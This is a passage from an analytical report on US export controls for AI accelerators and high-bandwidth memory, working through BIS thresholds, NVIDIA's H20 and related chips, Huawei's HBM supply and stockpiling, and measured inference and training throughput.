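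BIS introduced performance density to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together match a restricted one. The H100's logic die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or 19.4. At the same density, a chip with a TPP of 4,799 would need only about 247 square millimetres. Ten of these chips would have about the same combined TPP as three H100s and use about the same amount of silicon, but a control based on TPP alone would not cover them.

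BIS could have lowered the TPP threshold instead. CSET thinks officials probably wanted a limit of 1,600 but that this would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming cards, which they did not want to control. NVIDIA's V100 from 2017, for example, has a TPP of 2,000, but its die measures 815 square millimetres, so its density is only 2.5. A density test can separate an old chip like this from a modern one with the same TPP.

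### The thresholds and the data-centre criterion

A chip falls under 3A090.a if it has either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

It falls under 3A090.b if it has either:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

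A data-centre chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 therefore stays outside both paragraphs if its density is below 3.2. If its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800, its density has to be below 1.6. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is outside both paragraphs at any density.

Data-centre chips under 3A090.a need a licence for China, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. For those under 3A090.b, BIS created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exporter notifies BIS before shipping to China, and BIS has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. BIS declined to publish a list of eligible chips because its decision also depends on the buyer, the intended use and the quantity. In the preamble, it described chips in this lower tier as ones that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems.

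The rule is more lenient towards chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. These chips fall outside 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their density. They fall under 3A090.a if their TPP is 4,800 or more, but can then use the NAC exception. CSET says that BIS and companies' lawyers look for data-centre features, such as a socket for a high-bandwidth connection, and for public marketing that mentions data centres.

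This criterion is the main reason gaming cards avoid the full licence requirement. NVIDIA's RTX 4080 has a TPP of about 3,120 and a density of about 8.2, so it would need a full licence if NVIDIA sold it for data centres. Modern gaming cards use recent manufacturing processes, so a density test alone would classify them as advanced chips.

Relying on design and marketing also leaves room for dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), a US trade group, asked BIS to define a data centre as a facility that provides shared access to applications and data through complex computing, network and storage infrastructure. It wanted to separate shared facilities used for training from the more widely distributed equipment used for inference. It also proposed exempting chips that anyone can buy from retail stock and install without much help. This exemption would have covered the RTX 4090,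 whose TPP is higher than the A100's.

### The rules applied to real chips

The table applies the thresholds to eight NVIDIA products. The TPP and density figures for the H20, L20 and L2 come from 3DTested's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed*. The other values are calculated from NVIDIA's published speeds and commonly reported die sizes.

| Chip | TPP | Logic die area (mm²) | Density | For data centres? | Rule for China from November 2023 |
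|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Yes | Outside 3A090 |
| A800 | ~4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes | Licence |
| RTX 4090 | ~5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | No | NAC notification |
| RTX 4080 | ~3,120 | 379 | 8.2 | No | Outside 3A090 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Yes | Outside 3A090 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Yes | Outside 3A090 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | Yes | Outside 3A090 |

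The H100 exceeds both limits in 3A090.a by more than a factor of three, so NVIDIA could not have brought it under them with a small change.

The RTX 4090 performs about 330 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285. That puts it in 3A090.a, but as a gaming card it can use the NAC exception. NVIDIA only had to reduce the card's arithmetic speed by a little over 9 percent to take it out of the entry. In a later analysis of general-purpose processors, CSET lists a reduced version, the RTX 4090D, among the chips that NVIDIA made for China by disabling parts of existing designs.

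The H20 has the same die as the H100, as Wccftech reported in November 2023, but only about 15 percent of its arithmetic speed. It peaks at 296 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Dividing by the die area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of 2.9. The H20 meets only one of the two conditions in each branch of 3A090.b. Its TPP is 32 points too low for the branch that starts at 2,400, and its density is about 9 percent below the 3.2 required by the branch that starts at a TPP of 1,600.

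NVIDIA designed the two smaller chips to be just as close to the limits. The L20's density is 2 percent below 3.2. The L2's density of 5.2 would put it in 3A090.b, but its TPP is 56 points below 1,600, the minimum at which the density tests apply. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, described NVIDIA as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

The L20, which uses the same die design as the RTX 4090, also shows how much the data-centre criterion matters. NVIDIA could sell that design in China without a licence or notification at a TPP of up to 4,799 in a gaming card, but only at 1,912 in the L20. A gaming card is less useful in a large cluster because it has less memory and no fast links, but its arithmetic units are the same.

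With the interconnect condition gone, NVIDIA could also give the H20 the H100's full link speed of about 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the H800's. Yet BIS had added performance density because it worried about buyers combining many weaker chips, which fast links make easier.

The thresholds also covered some products that BIS had probably not considered. Makers of CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, have been adding units for the matrix arithmetic that AI uses. CSET found that 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs appeared to fall under the NAC exception. Three Tachyum CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip appeared to need a full licence.

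CPU makers rarely publish a figure for operations per second, so CSET calculated it by multiplying the operations each core performs per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. It noted that BIS had not said whether to use the normal or the boosted clock speed, a choice that can determine whether a CPU falls under 3A090.b. Suppose a CPU has 64 cores that each perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, and 1,500 square millimetres of logic. At a boosted 2.9 gigahertz, its TPP is about 3,040 and its density 2.0, which puts it in 3A090.b. Using the normal speed of 1.9 gigahertz lowers its TPP to about 1,990 and its density to 1.3, which takes it out of that category.

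### How much silicon it takes to escape

Performance density is TPP divided by die area, so a designer can lower it by making the die larger. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,368 needs an area of more than 2,368 ÷ 3.2 = 740 square millimetres to stay below the density limit of 3.2 and outside 3A090.b. The H20's die area is 814 square millimetres.

| TPP | Area needed to leave 3A090.a (mm²) | Area needed to leave 3A090.b as well (mm²) |
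|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 270 | 500 |
| 2,399 | 405 | 750 |
| 2,400 | 405 | 1,500 |
| 4,799 | 811 | 3,000 |

At a TPP of 2,400, the density limit falls from 3.2 to 1.6, which doubles the required area. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the optical equipment used to print chips limits the size of a single die. The usual maximum is about 858 square millimetres. A single-die chip can therefore escape both paragraphs only with a TPP below 2,400, and the H20's TPP is almost 99 percent of that. A chip with a higher TPP would need at least two very large dies to escape them, and one close to 4,800 would need at least four.

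As a rough estimate of the cost, suppose a finished 300-millimetre wafer costs $16,000 and has one defect per 10 square centimetres. At the H100's performance density, a chip with a TPP of 2,399 would need a die of about 124 square millimetres. About 510 of these dies fit on a wafer and 450 have no defects, so each working die costs about $36. Only about 70 dies of 750 square millimetres fit, and 33 of those have no defects, which raises the cost to about $485 each.

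The real difference is probably smaller, because a chip that uses only a fraction of its arithmetic units can still work when some are defective. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that NVIDIA already builds spare units into its chips for this reason. If all 70 large dies were usable, each would cost about $230. The density rule would then add about $200 to $450 to the cost of the silicon, which is not much for a data-centre chip that sells for thousands of dollars. Even the 3,000 square millimetres needed for a TPP of 4,799 would cost only about $900 to $1,900 on the same assumptions, although joining four such dies in one package would be difficult and expensive.

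The larger loss is in manufacturing capacity. An H20 takes up as much of a wafer as an H100, so when advanced production lines are full, NVIDIA has to give up roughly one H100 for every H20 it makes. The density limit therefore discourages exports more when chips are scarce than when factories have spare capacity.

The Semiconductor Industry Association questioned whether the density test made sense for chips with a TPP below 4,800. Data-centre chips in this range could not use the NAC exception if their density was 5.92 or more, and the association saw no "national-security-based or other logical reason" for excluding them. It pointed out that BIS treated chips below 4,800 as less powerful.

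For the buyer, the association has a point, because two chips with the same TPP, memory and links do the same work whatever the size of their dies. CSET describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, since newer designs usually perform more operations in less space and with less energy. But the H20 is made with the same process as the H100 and has roughly the density of the V100, because most of its arithmetic capacity is switched off. Density does affect how many exempt chips a manufacturer can produce from a given amount of silicon. To match one H100 with single-die chips just outside 3A090.b, a manufacturer needs about 4,950 square millimetres of silicon, six times as much as the H100 uses.

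This effect disappears below a TPP of 1,600, where there is no density limit. Ten chips with a TPP of 1,583 each would together match an H100. At the H100's density, each would need about 81 square millimetres, so the ten would use no more silicon than one H100. However, the manufacturer would have to make ten packages, each with its own memory and links, and if it bonded the chips to a common board, their TPP would be added together.

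The definition of area also affects how designers use the extra silicon. SRAM on the logic die counts towards the area but adds nothing to TPP. A designer who needs a large die anyway can fill the unused space with SRAM, which lowers the performance density and lets the chip fetch less data from external memory. The rule therefore gives designers a reason to add SRAM, which can make a chip better at memory-bound work.

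### Training, inference and memory

TPP is a reasonable measure for pretraining, which is mostly limited by arithmetic. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and would have needed about 13,700 H20s to do it as quickly, assuming both chips ran at the same share of their peak speed. The H20 might reach a somewhat higher share, because it has more memory bandwidth and faster links than the H800 but does much less arithmetic. Even so, a cluster of that size would cost far more to build and power, and spreading the work over so many chips would be harder. The October 2023 rule therefore made large training runs substantially harder with the chips NVIDIA could still sell in China, which the 2022 rule had not done.

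Neither TPP nor performance density depends on a chip's memory capacity or bandwidth. CSET notes that the theoretical peak used for TPP assumes that memory bandwidth is not a bottleneck, and HBM does not count towards the die area used to calculate density. NVIDIA could therefore give the H20 more and faster memory than the H100 without changing the H20's TPP or density. This memory made the H20 well suited to decode.

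The gap between two chips depends heavily on the measure used. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the B300's TPP at 23.6 times the H20's, but its memory bandwidth is only about twice as high. They also found that the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's data-centre chips took more than three years to double, over twice as long as their 16-bit arithmetic speed. As long as that continues, a fixed TPP limit will hold buyers back much more in work limited by arithmetic than by memory.

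Memory played a small part in the October 2023 rule, as a warning sign for manufacturers. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, now had to investigate further if a customer's product would contain both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS used HBM to recognise possible AI chips but did not yet limit HBM itself.

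## December 2024: high-bandwidth memory controlled as a component

Until late 2024, Chinese companies could buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with few restrictions. The 2022 and 2023 rules placed countrywide restrictions on logic chips but not on the memory that AI chips use, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. On December 2, 2024, BIS added paragraph c to entry 3A090 to control HBM as a separate component. A Chinese company that designs its own AI chip now needs a licence to import the memory for it.

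### How HBM is built

HBM stores data in the same way as ordinary DRAM, but manufacturers arrange and connect the dies differently. They thin the dies, stack eight or twelve of them, and link them with through-silicon vias, tiny vertical connections through the silicon. A logic die at the bottom of the stack handles the traffic with the processor. A packaging company then mounts several stacks beside the processor on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with very dense copper wiring. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, trace the design to work at AMD in the mid-2000s. SK Hynix, AMD's South Korean partner, produced the first HBM chip in 2013.

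The interposer has room for a very wide interface. A stack of HBM2E, an improved version of second-generation HBM, has 1,024 data lines. At 3.2 gigabits per second per line, it delivers 1,024 × 3.2 ÷ 8, or about 410 gigabytes per second. GDDR6, a type of memory common on gaming cards, can run each line five times as fast, but one chip has only 32 lines and delivers 64 gigabytes per second. According to Micron, a US memory maker, typical systems have four to six HBM2E stacks or up to 12 GDDR6 chips in the standard layout. Six HBM2E stacks provide about 2.5 terabytes per second, while 12 GDDR6 chips provide about 0.8.

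A better processor cannot make up the difference, because its external memory connections must fit along the edges of the die. The research group Epoch AI points out in a 2026 analysis of Huawei's chips that doubling a die's width quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the perimeter. Designers therefore need as much bandwidth as possible from each millimetre of edge.

Huawei's Ascend 950 shows how much the memory matters. It comes in two versions with the same compute die. The 950DT has HBM and reads 4 terabytes per second, while the 950PR probably has a cheaper type of memory and reads 1.6. For a model with 70 gigabytes of weights, reading the weights once takes 17.5 milliseconds on the 950DT and 44 on the 950PR, so a single user would get at most 57 tokens per second from the 950DT and 23 from the 950PR.

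SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97 percent of HBM wafer production, according to Grunewald and Akula. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) gives their shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 as 50, 33 and 18 percent. This concentration makes HBM easier to control than most components. Since SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, BIS relies on a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools.

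### What 3A090.c covers

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) defines the new control parameter as follows:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack in GB/s ÷ area of the stack in mm²

Paragraph c of ECCN 3A090 controls memory with a memory bandwidth density greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit. The definition covers any DRAM above the limit, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standards, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the control with a proprietary design.

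The licence requirement covers HBM shipped to China, Macau and other arms-embargoed destinations. It also covers HBM sent elsewhere if the exporter knows that the recipient's headquarters or parent company is in one of those places, so a Chinese chip designer cannot simply take delivery through a foreign subsidiary.

BIS created a licence exception for stacks with a density below 3.3. *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* requires the seller to have its headquarters in the United States or one of a group of partner countries, sell directly to the company that designed the chip, and ship directly to the packaging site. The finished chip must stay outside 3A090.a and b. A packaging company from any other country must return the finished chips to the seller, which checks that they contain as many stacks as it sent. If the numbers differ by more than 1 percent, the seller must resolve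 the discrepancy before shipping anything more to that designer or packaging site. The exception lets companies keep using packaging plants in China for weaker chips without allowing those plants to keep the memory.

3A090.c does not cover memory that is already packaged with a processor, as long as the package's main function is processing. The small logic die at the bottom of a memory stack does not count as a processor for this purpose.

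### The density of real stacks

Manufacturers rarely publish the area of their stacks, and The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* says it is unclear which areas BIS used in its calculation, so any figures are approximate. The table uses typical speeds and commonly reported or estimated sizes, and includes a GDDR6 package for comparison.

| Memory | Data lines × Gbit/s per line | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Status under 3A090.c |
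|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | 32 × 16 | 64 | ~168 | ~0.4 | Outside |
| HBM2 | 1,024 × 2.0 | 256 | ~92 | ~2.8 | Controlled, exception possible |
| HBM2E | 1,024 × 3.6 | 461 | ~110 | ~4.2 | Controlled |
| HBM3 | 1,024 × 6.4 | 819 | ~121 | ~6.8 | Controlled |

The limit of 2 falls within a wide gap between ordinary memory and HBM. The limit of 3.3 separates HBM2 from HBM2E only roughly. A faster HBM2 stack with a bandwidth of 307 gigabytes per second would have a density of about 3.3, as would a 125-square-millimetre HBM2E stack with 410 gigabytes per second.

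BIS used density because a limit on the bandwidth of each stack would have been easy to avoid. If the limit had been 400 gigabytes per second, a manufacturer could have replaced one HBM2E stack with two half-size stacks of about 230 gigabytes per second each. Both would have been below the limit, but together they would have taken up the same space beside the processor and delivered the same bandwidth. BIS mentions this workaround and thought it would involve "little additional cost". Under the density test, each half-size stack still has a density of 4.2.

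A manufacturer could also try to lower the density by making the stack larger, as NVIDIA did with the H20's oversized logic die, but this is much less practical for memory. An HBM3 stack would need to cover about 410 square millimetres, half the area of an H100's logic die, to get down to 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A processor with eight such stacks would need an enormous interposer.

The definition may leave a loophole, because when a stack sits inside a package, the exporter divides bandwidth by the area of the package. On a literal reading, an HBM2E stack in a package larger than about 230 square millimetres would fall outside the entry. This would help only a chip designer who could remove the stack and remount it beside a processor.

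### Building chips and buying chips

A government can restrict memory to stop Chinese companies from building competitive AI chips, or to stop them from buying finished chips with high memory bandwidth. Paragraph c serves only the first aim. BIS wrote that Chinese AI chips rely on imported HBM and that the control should slow China's attempts to produce such chips itself.

BIS considered the existing chip controls "sufficient" for memory inside a finished chip. But those controls had no memory threshold, so the H20 remained outside 3A090 after December 2024 despite its large and fast HBM. A Chinese cloud company could therefore import HBM attached to an H20, while Huawei needed a licence to import stacks of the same kind of memory for an Ascend chip. The mismatch continued after the H20 lost its exemption. McGuire notes that the H200, which the US government decided in December 2025 to allow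 into China, uses HBM3E, a newer generation of memory that China cannot buy separately.

One argument for treating HBM stacks and finished chips differently is that imported stacks help Huawei establish a product line, while imported NVIDIA chips compete with it. Grunewald and Akula describe this as part of the reasoning behind the H200 decision and argue that strong HBM controls are essential for it to work. However, if the concern is how much inference Chinese companies can run, it matters little whether the chips are Huawei's or NVIDIA's. BIS began to address the memory bandwidth of finished chips only in April 2025.

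The exemption for packaged memory also created a smuggling route. Grunewald and Akula report that in late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove the memory. SemiAnalysis describes these processors as non-functional. If so, processing could hardly have been the product's main function and the exemption should not have applied, but an official inspecting the shipment would have had to notice this.

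### The stockpile

BIS announced the control on December 2, 2024, but did not require compliance until December 31. Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks to China in that month, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). Chinese companies had already been buying heavily because US officials had been signalling a control for about nine months. The report estimates that China obtained 13 million stacks in total, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. That was enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best chip in 2025, which use eight stacks each.

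Patel and colleagues describe the rule as covering memory more advanced than HBM2E, but by the density measure it covers HBM2E too. The stockpiling is consistent with this broader reading. Epoch AI reports that the Samsung stockpile was largely HBM2E, and companies would have had less reason to rush it into China if they could have kept buying it.

Epoch AI expected Huawei to use up its stockpile during 2026. It assumed that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and that a fifth of them went to waste in packaging. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, leaving 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. The one-month delay therefore postponed much of the control's effect by well over a year.

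### Whether memory or logic limits Huawei's output

In December 2024 the analyst Ray Wang, in *Export Controls and HBM*, predicted that the control would constrain China's AI development. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, would have enough capacity by the end of that year that logic dies would no longer be the bottleneck. With enough HBM for every die, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. But they expected ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

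Grunewald and Akula were more optimistic about Chinese memory production. They estimated that China would produce about 7 million units of HBM in 2026, enough for some 600,000 chips comparable to the H100, though they call the estimate highly uncertain. They refer to these units as "dies", but the result only works if they mean whole stacks (7 million ÷ 8 stacks per chip × 70 percent yield ≈ 610,000 chips).

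McGuire puts more weight on logic. He points out that Huawei's 2026 chips have a lower TPP than the 910C, which he thinks could mean SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips at scale. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, had made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in violation of the controls, so the number of 910Cs sold is weak evidence of what SMIC can do. Epoch AI also sees signs of a logic problem. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect.

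These views can be reconciled, because SMIC's process limits how good each Ascend chip can be, while the supply of memory limits how many Huawei can finish. The evidence seems stronger for memory as the limit on the number of chips. Patel and colleagues note that in trade talks China asked the United States to relax the HBM controls, but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. Huawei also designed half of its expected 2026 output to work without HBM, which would make little sense if it had enough.

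Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025. The table gives its breakdown by source of memory. The last column multiplies the number of chips by their bandwidth.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Share of total bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably not HBM | 750,000 | 1.6 | 31% |
| 910C | HBM stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 3.2 | 36% |
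| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 4.0 | 8% |

On these figures, Huawei's output nearly doubled in 2026, whereas Patel and colleagues had expected it to fall without smuggling. But the number of chips with HBM fell slightly, to about 750,000, and more than two thirds of those used foreign memory. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM contain about a million stacks. Even allowing for packaging losses and for stacks that went to other chip designers, Chinese production was probably well below the 7 million stacks that Grunewald and Akula expected.

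The smuggling figures are the weakest in the table. Patel and colleagues believed the Taiwanese route had closed, because the revenue of the companies involved had returned to normal. Epoch AI bases its estimate on later revenue figures from two Samsung distributors, treating anything above the usual level as smuggled HBM. It calls the result highly speculative.

### Chips that use other memory

Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses memory similar to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones and laptops, which CXMT already made in large volumes. The evidence is indirect. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the compute dies to be HBM. CXMT may also have designed a custom product for Huawei.

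Patel and colleagues had dismissed LPDDR and GDDR as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. That is largely true of decode but much less so of prefill, the task Huawei designed the 950PR for. The Ascend 950 peaks at about 1,000 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. At that rate, the arithmetic for a 2,000-token prompt takes at least 280 milliseconds on the 70-billion-parameter model. The 950PR can read the weights in only 44 milliseconds, so the 950DT's faster memory would barely speed up prefill. An operator can therefore use 950PRs to process prompts and save the scarcer 950DTs for generating answers.

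Using cheaper memory for the stage of inference that needs the least bandwidth thus gets around part of the HBM control. Epoch AI found no sign in Huawei's roadmap through 2029 that the company plans to use cheaper memory more widely, but notes that plans may change if the shortage is severe enough. Other designers avoid external memory by keeping data in SRAM on the processor.

### Chinese HBM at the end of 2026

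CXMT had begun making HBM3E by late 2026, but only in small quantities and with many defects. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported the start of small-scale production. In late October, two people familiar with the company's plans told Reuters that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers, and one of the two expected limited production within two months. These reports could both be right if the earlier output was a trial run. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* said mass production was possible in 2027.

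Reuters' sources said that only about 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. A manufacturer with a 25 percent yield has to start almost three times as many stacks as one with a 70 percent yield to get the same number of good ones. One source said CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in testing, which would still be a large improvement on the HBM2E in Huawei's stockpile. The leading makers had moved on to HBM4, which doubles the interface to 2,048 lines and delivers up to 2 terabytes per second per stack under the industry standard, according to All About Circuits.

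Huawei announced "proprietary" HBM in September 2025. Grunewald and Akula thought that CXMT might make most of it, or that Huawei and partners might. The 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, depends on this memory. Huawei lists versions of the chip with 144 and 96 gigabytes. Epoch AI expects the 2026 chips to have 96 gigabytes, because CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce stacks of eight dies than of twelve.

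BIS also tried to slow Chinese HBM production directly. The December 2024 rule controls machines for etching through-silicon vias if they can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, quickly and uniformly enough for mass production. But the rule exempts equipment makers from Japan and the Netherlands, and Patel and colleagues report that CXMT could still buy leading machines for this step from Japanese suppliers. At the same time, BIS added 140 companies to its list of restricted foreign organisations but left out CXMT, an omission that Grunewald and Akula attribute to Japanese lobbying. According to an analysis they cite, CXMT had probably acquired enough equipment for its HBM production through 2026 or 2027.

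### The memory shortage as a confounding factor

Memory was scarce worldwide in 2026, which makes the effect of the control harder to isolate. Reuters reported that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose. Some of that increase would have happened without the export control. Epoch AI notes that rising costs and limited supply led even NVIDIA, the largest HBM buyer, to plan less memory for its next flagship chip than it had originally intended.

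The shortage also changes what Chinese companies would have bought if BIS had not acted. In 2024 Samsung had millions of stacks to sell to China because, according to Patel and colleagues, it had failed to win orders for Western AI chips. By the second quarter of 2026 Samsung had a third of the world's HBM revenue. Without the control, Huawei would have had to outbid much richer customers for scarce memory. The control therefore probably deprived China of fewer stacks in 2026 than the 2024 shipments suggest.

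The control did have some effect of its own, however. Reuters' sources said that HBM from unofficial channels could cost Chinese chipmakers several times as much as usual. A worldwide shortage raises prices for everyone, but it does not explain why Chinese buyers turned to unofficial channels.

### How long the control will bind

The argument that domestic supply will end the constraint is based on CXMT's size. Patel and colleagues, who strongly support the control, write that China could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of its DRAM wafer capacity. CXMT already has the wafers and mainly lacks the equipment and experience to turn them into HBM. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT's HBM production will grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028.

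In Epoch AI's model, NVIDIA has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and 11 times as much by 2028. But with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's total arithmetic performance in 2028 is just 1 percent of NVIDIA's, because NVIDIA's chips will by then perform about nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's. Huawei's total memory bandwidth is 3.2 percent of NVIDIA's.

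Smuggling would not close the gap either. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers provided in 2028, which would cost more than $40 billion, it would reach about 11 percent of NVIDIA's arithmetic performance. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

Epoch AI also modeled an optimistic case for 2030, in which China's HBM production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, compared with 880,000 in 2026 using memory from all sources. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei can get enough logic dies and packaging to use all this memory, which is far from certain.

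The control will most likely have its greatest effect in 2027, when the stockpile is gone and CXMT's yields are probably still low, and less effect each year after that. If CXMT reaches yields close to SK Hynix's sooner, the constraint could ease by 2028. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment would then limit Huawei more than restrictions on imported memory would.

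## The H20 and the licence requirement of April 2025

NVIDIA sold the H20 in China without a licence from 2024 until April 2025. The chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density were just under the October 2023 limits, and neither figure depends on memory. Intel took the same approach with two versions of its Gaudi 3 chip for China. TechNode (2024) reported that Intel cut their 16-bit speed from 1,835 trillion operations per second to 148 trillion but kept all 128 gigabytes of memory and the full bandwidth of 3.7 terabytes per second. The H20 has the same 16-bit speed as these Intel chips. NVIDIA later offered an H20 with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 96 and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 4.0, without changing the chip's TPP.

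### What the roofline model predicts

The H20 has about one seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed and about a fifth more memory bandwidth. It can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations and read 4.0 trillion bytes per second, so its turning point is 74 operations per byte, compared with about 590 for the H100. The H20 should be slightly faster than the H100 on work that needs fewer than 74 operations per byte, but should take 6.7 times as long on work that needs more than 590.

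For the same dense model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, the H20 reads the weights in 17.5 milliseconds and needs 0.47 milliseconds of arithmetic for each request in the batch. At a batch of 37, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, and larger batches no longer raise the H20's total output. The H100's total output matches the H20's at a batch of about 44 and keeps rising until about 300.

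| Task (70-billion-parameter model, one chip, ignoring the KV cache) | H20 | H100 | H20's speed relative to the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, 1 request | 57 tokens/s | 48 tokens/s | 1.19 |
| Decode, 37 requests | 2,110 tokens/s | 1,770 tokens/s | 1.19 |
| Decode, 128 requests | 2,110 tokens/s | 6,130 tokens/s | 0.35 |
| Decode, 300 requests | 2,110 tokens/s | 14,100 tokens/s | 0.15 |
| Prefill, 2,000-token prompt | 946 ms | 141 ms | 0.15 |

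Training is mostly compute-bound, so the ratio of 0.15 applies there too.

The KV cache changes the comparison in the H20's favour. After loading the weights, a single H100 has at most 10 gigabytes left for the cache, while an H20 has 26. If each conversation is 4,000 tokens long, the H100 has room for 15 users and the H20 for 39. At those batch sizes, the H20 could generate about 1,630 tokens per second in total and the H100 about 630.

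Operators can avoid this shortage by spreading the model over eight chips. Eight H100s then overtake eight H20s at roughly 70 users and are about twice as fast at 300. But once conversations exceed about 12,000 tokens, the H20s keep up with the H100s at any batch size, because both groups spend most of their time rereading the cache.

### Measured throughput

Several Chinese teams have compared the H20 with the H800, which has the same arithmetic speed and memory as the H100. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two chips in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It reports costs per token, based on rental prices of $1.85 an hour for an H20 and $5.28 for an H800. Those costs imply that an H20 generates tokens at about 95 percent of an H800's speed but trains at only about 11 percent.

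*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, compares a set of six H20s with a set of two H800s that costs about the same. On mathematics problems, which need long answers, the H20s took between 49 and 79 percent of the H800s' time, depending on the batch size. In a game with many turns, the model has to process a growing history repeatedly, which makes the task mostly prefill, and the H800s took as little as 53 percent of the H20s' time.

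The best comparison for large-scale serving combines two separate tests of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models. In *Together with SGLang*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that a server with eight H20s at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, processed 16,500 prompt tokens or generated 5,700 output tokens per second, with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by LMSYS, a research organisation that works on software for serving models, reports 50,302 and 17,373 tokens per second, respectively, for a server with eight H100s.

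| Task | Predicted speed of one H20 relative to one H100 or H800 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Generating answers in reinforcement learning (Yan and colleagues) | 1.19 at small batches | ~0.95 |
| Decode-heavy task (Gao and colleagues) | 1.19 at small batches | 0.42–0.68 |
| Prefill-heavy task (Gao and colleagues) | 0.15 | ~0.18 |
| Training (Yan and colleagues) | 0.15 | ~0.11 |
| Decode, DeepSeek model (Zhang and colleagues; LMSYS) | Depends on the batch | ~0.33 |
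| Prefill, DeepSeek model (Zhang and colleagues; LMSYS) | 0.15 | ~0.33 |

The last two rows are the least reliable. The H100 test spread decoding over 72 chips and the H20 test over 16, which left the H100s more memory for large batches. The H100 decode test also partly simulated a technique that generates several tokens at once. In prefill, the H20 does better than predicted because it is easier to keep busy. Counting only the arithmetic on the weights, the H20s ran at about 52 percent of their 8-bit peak and the H100s at about 24 percent.

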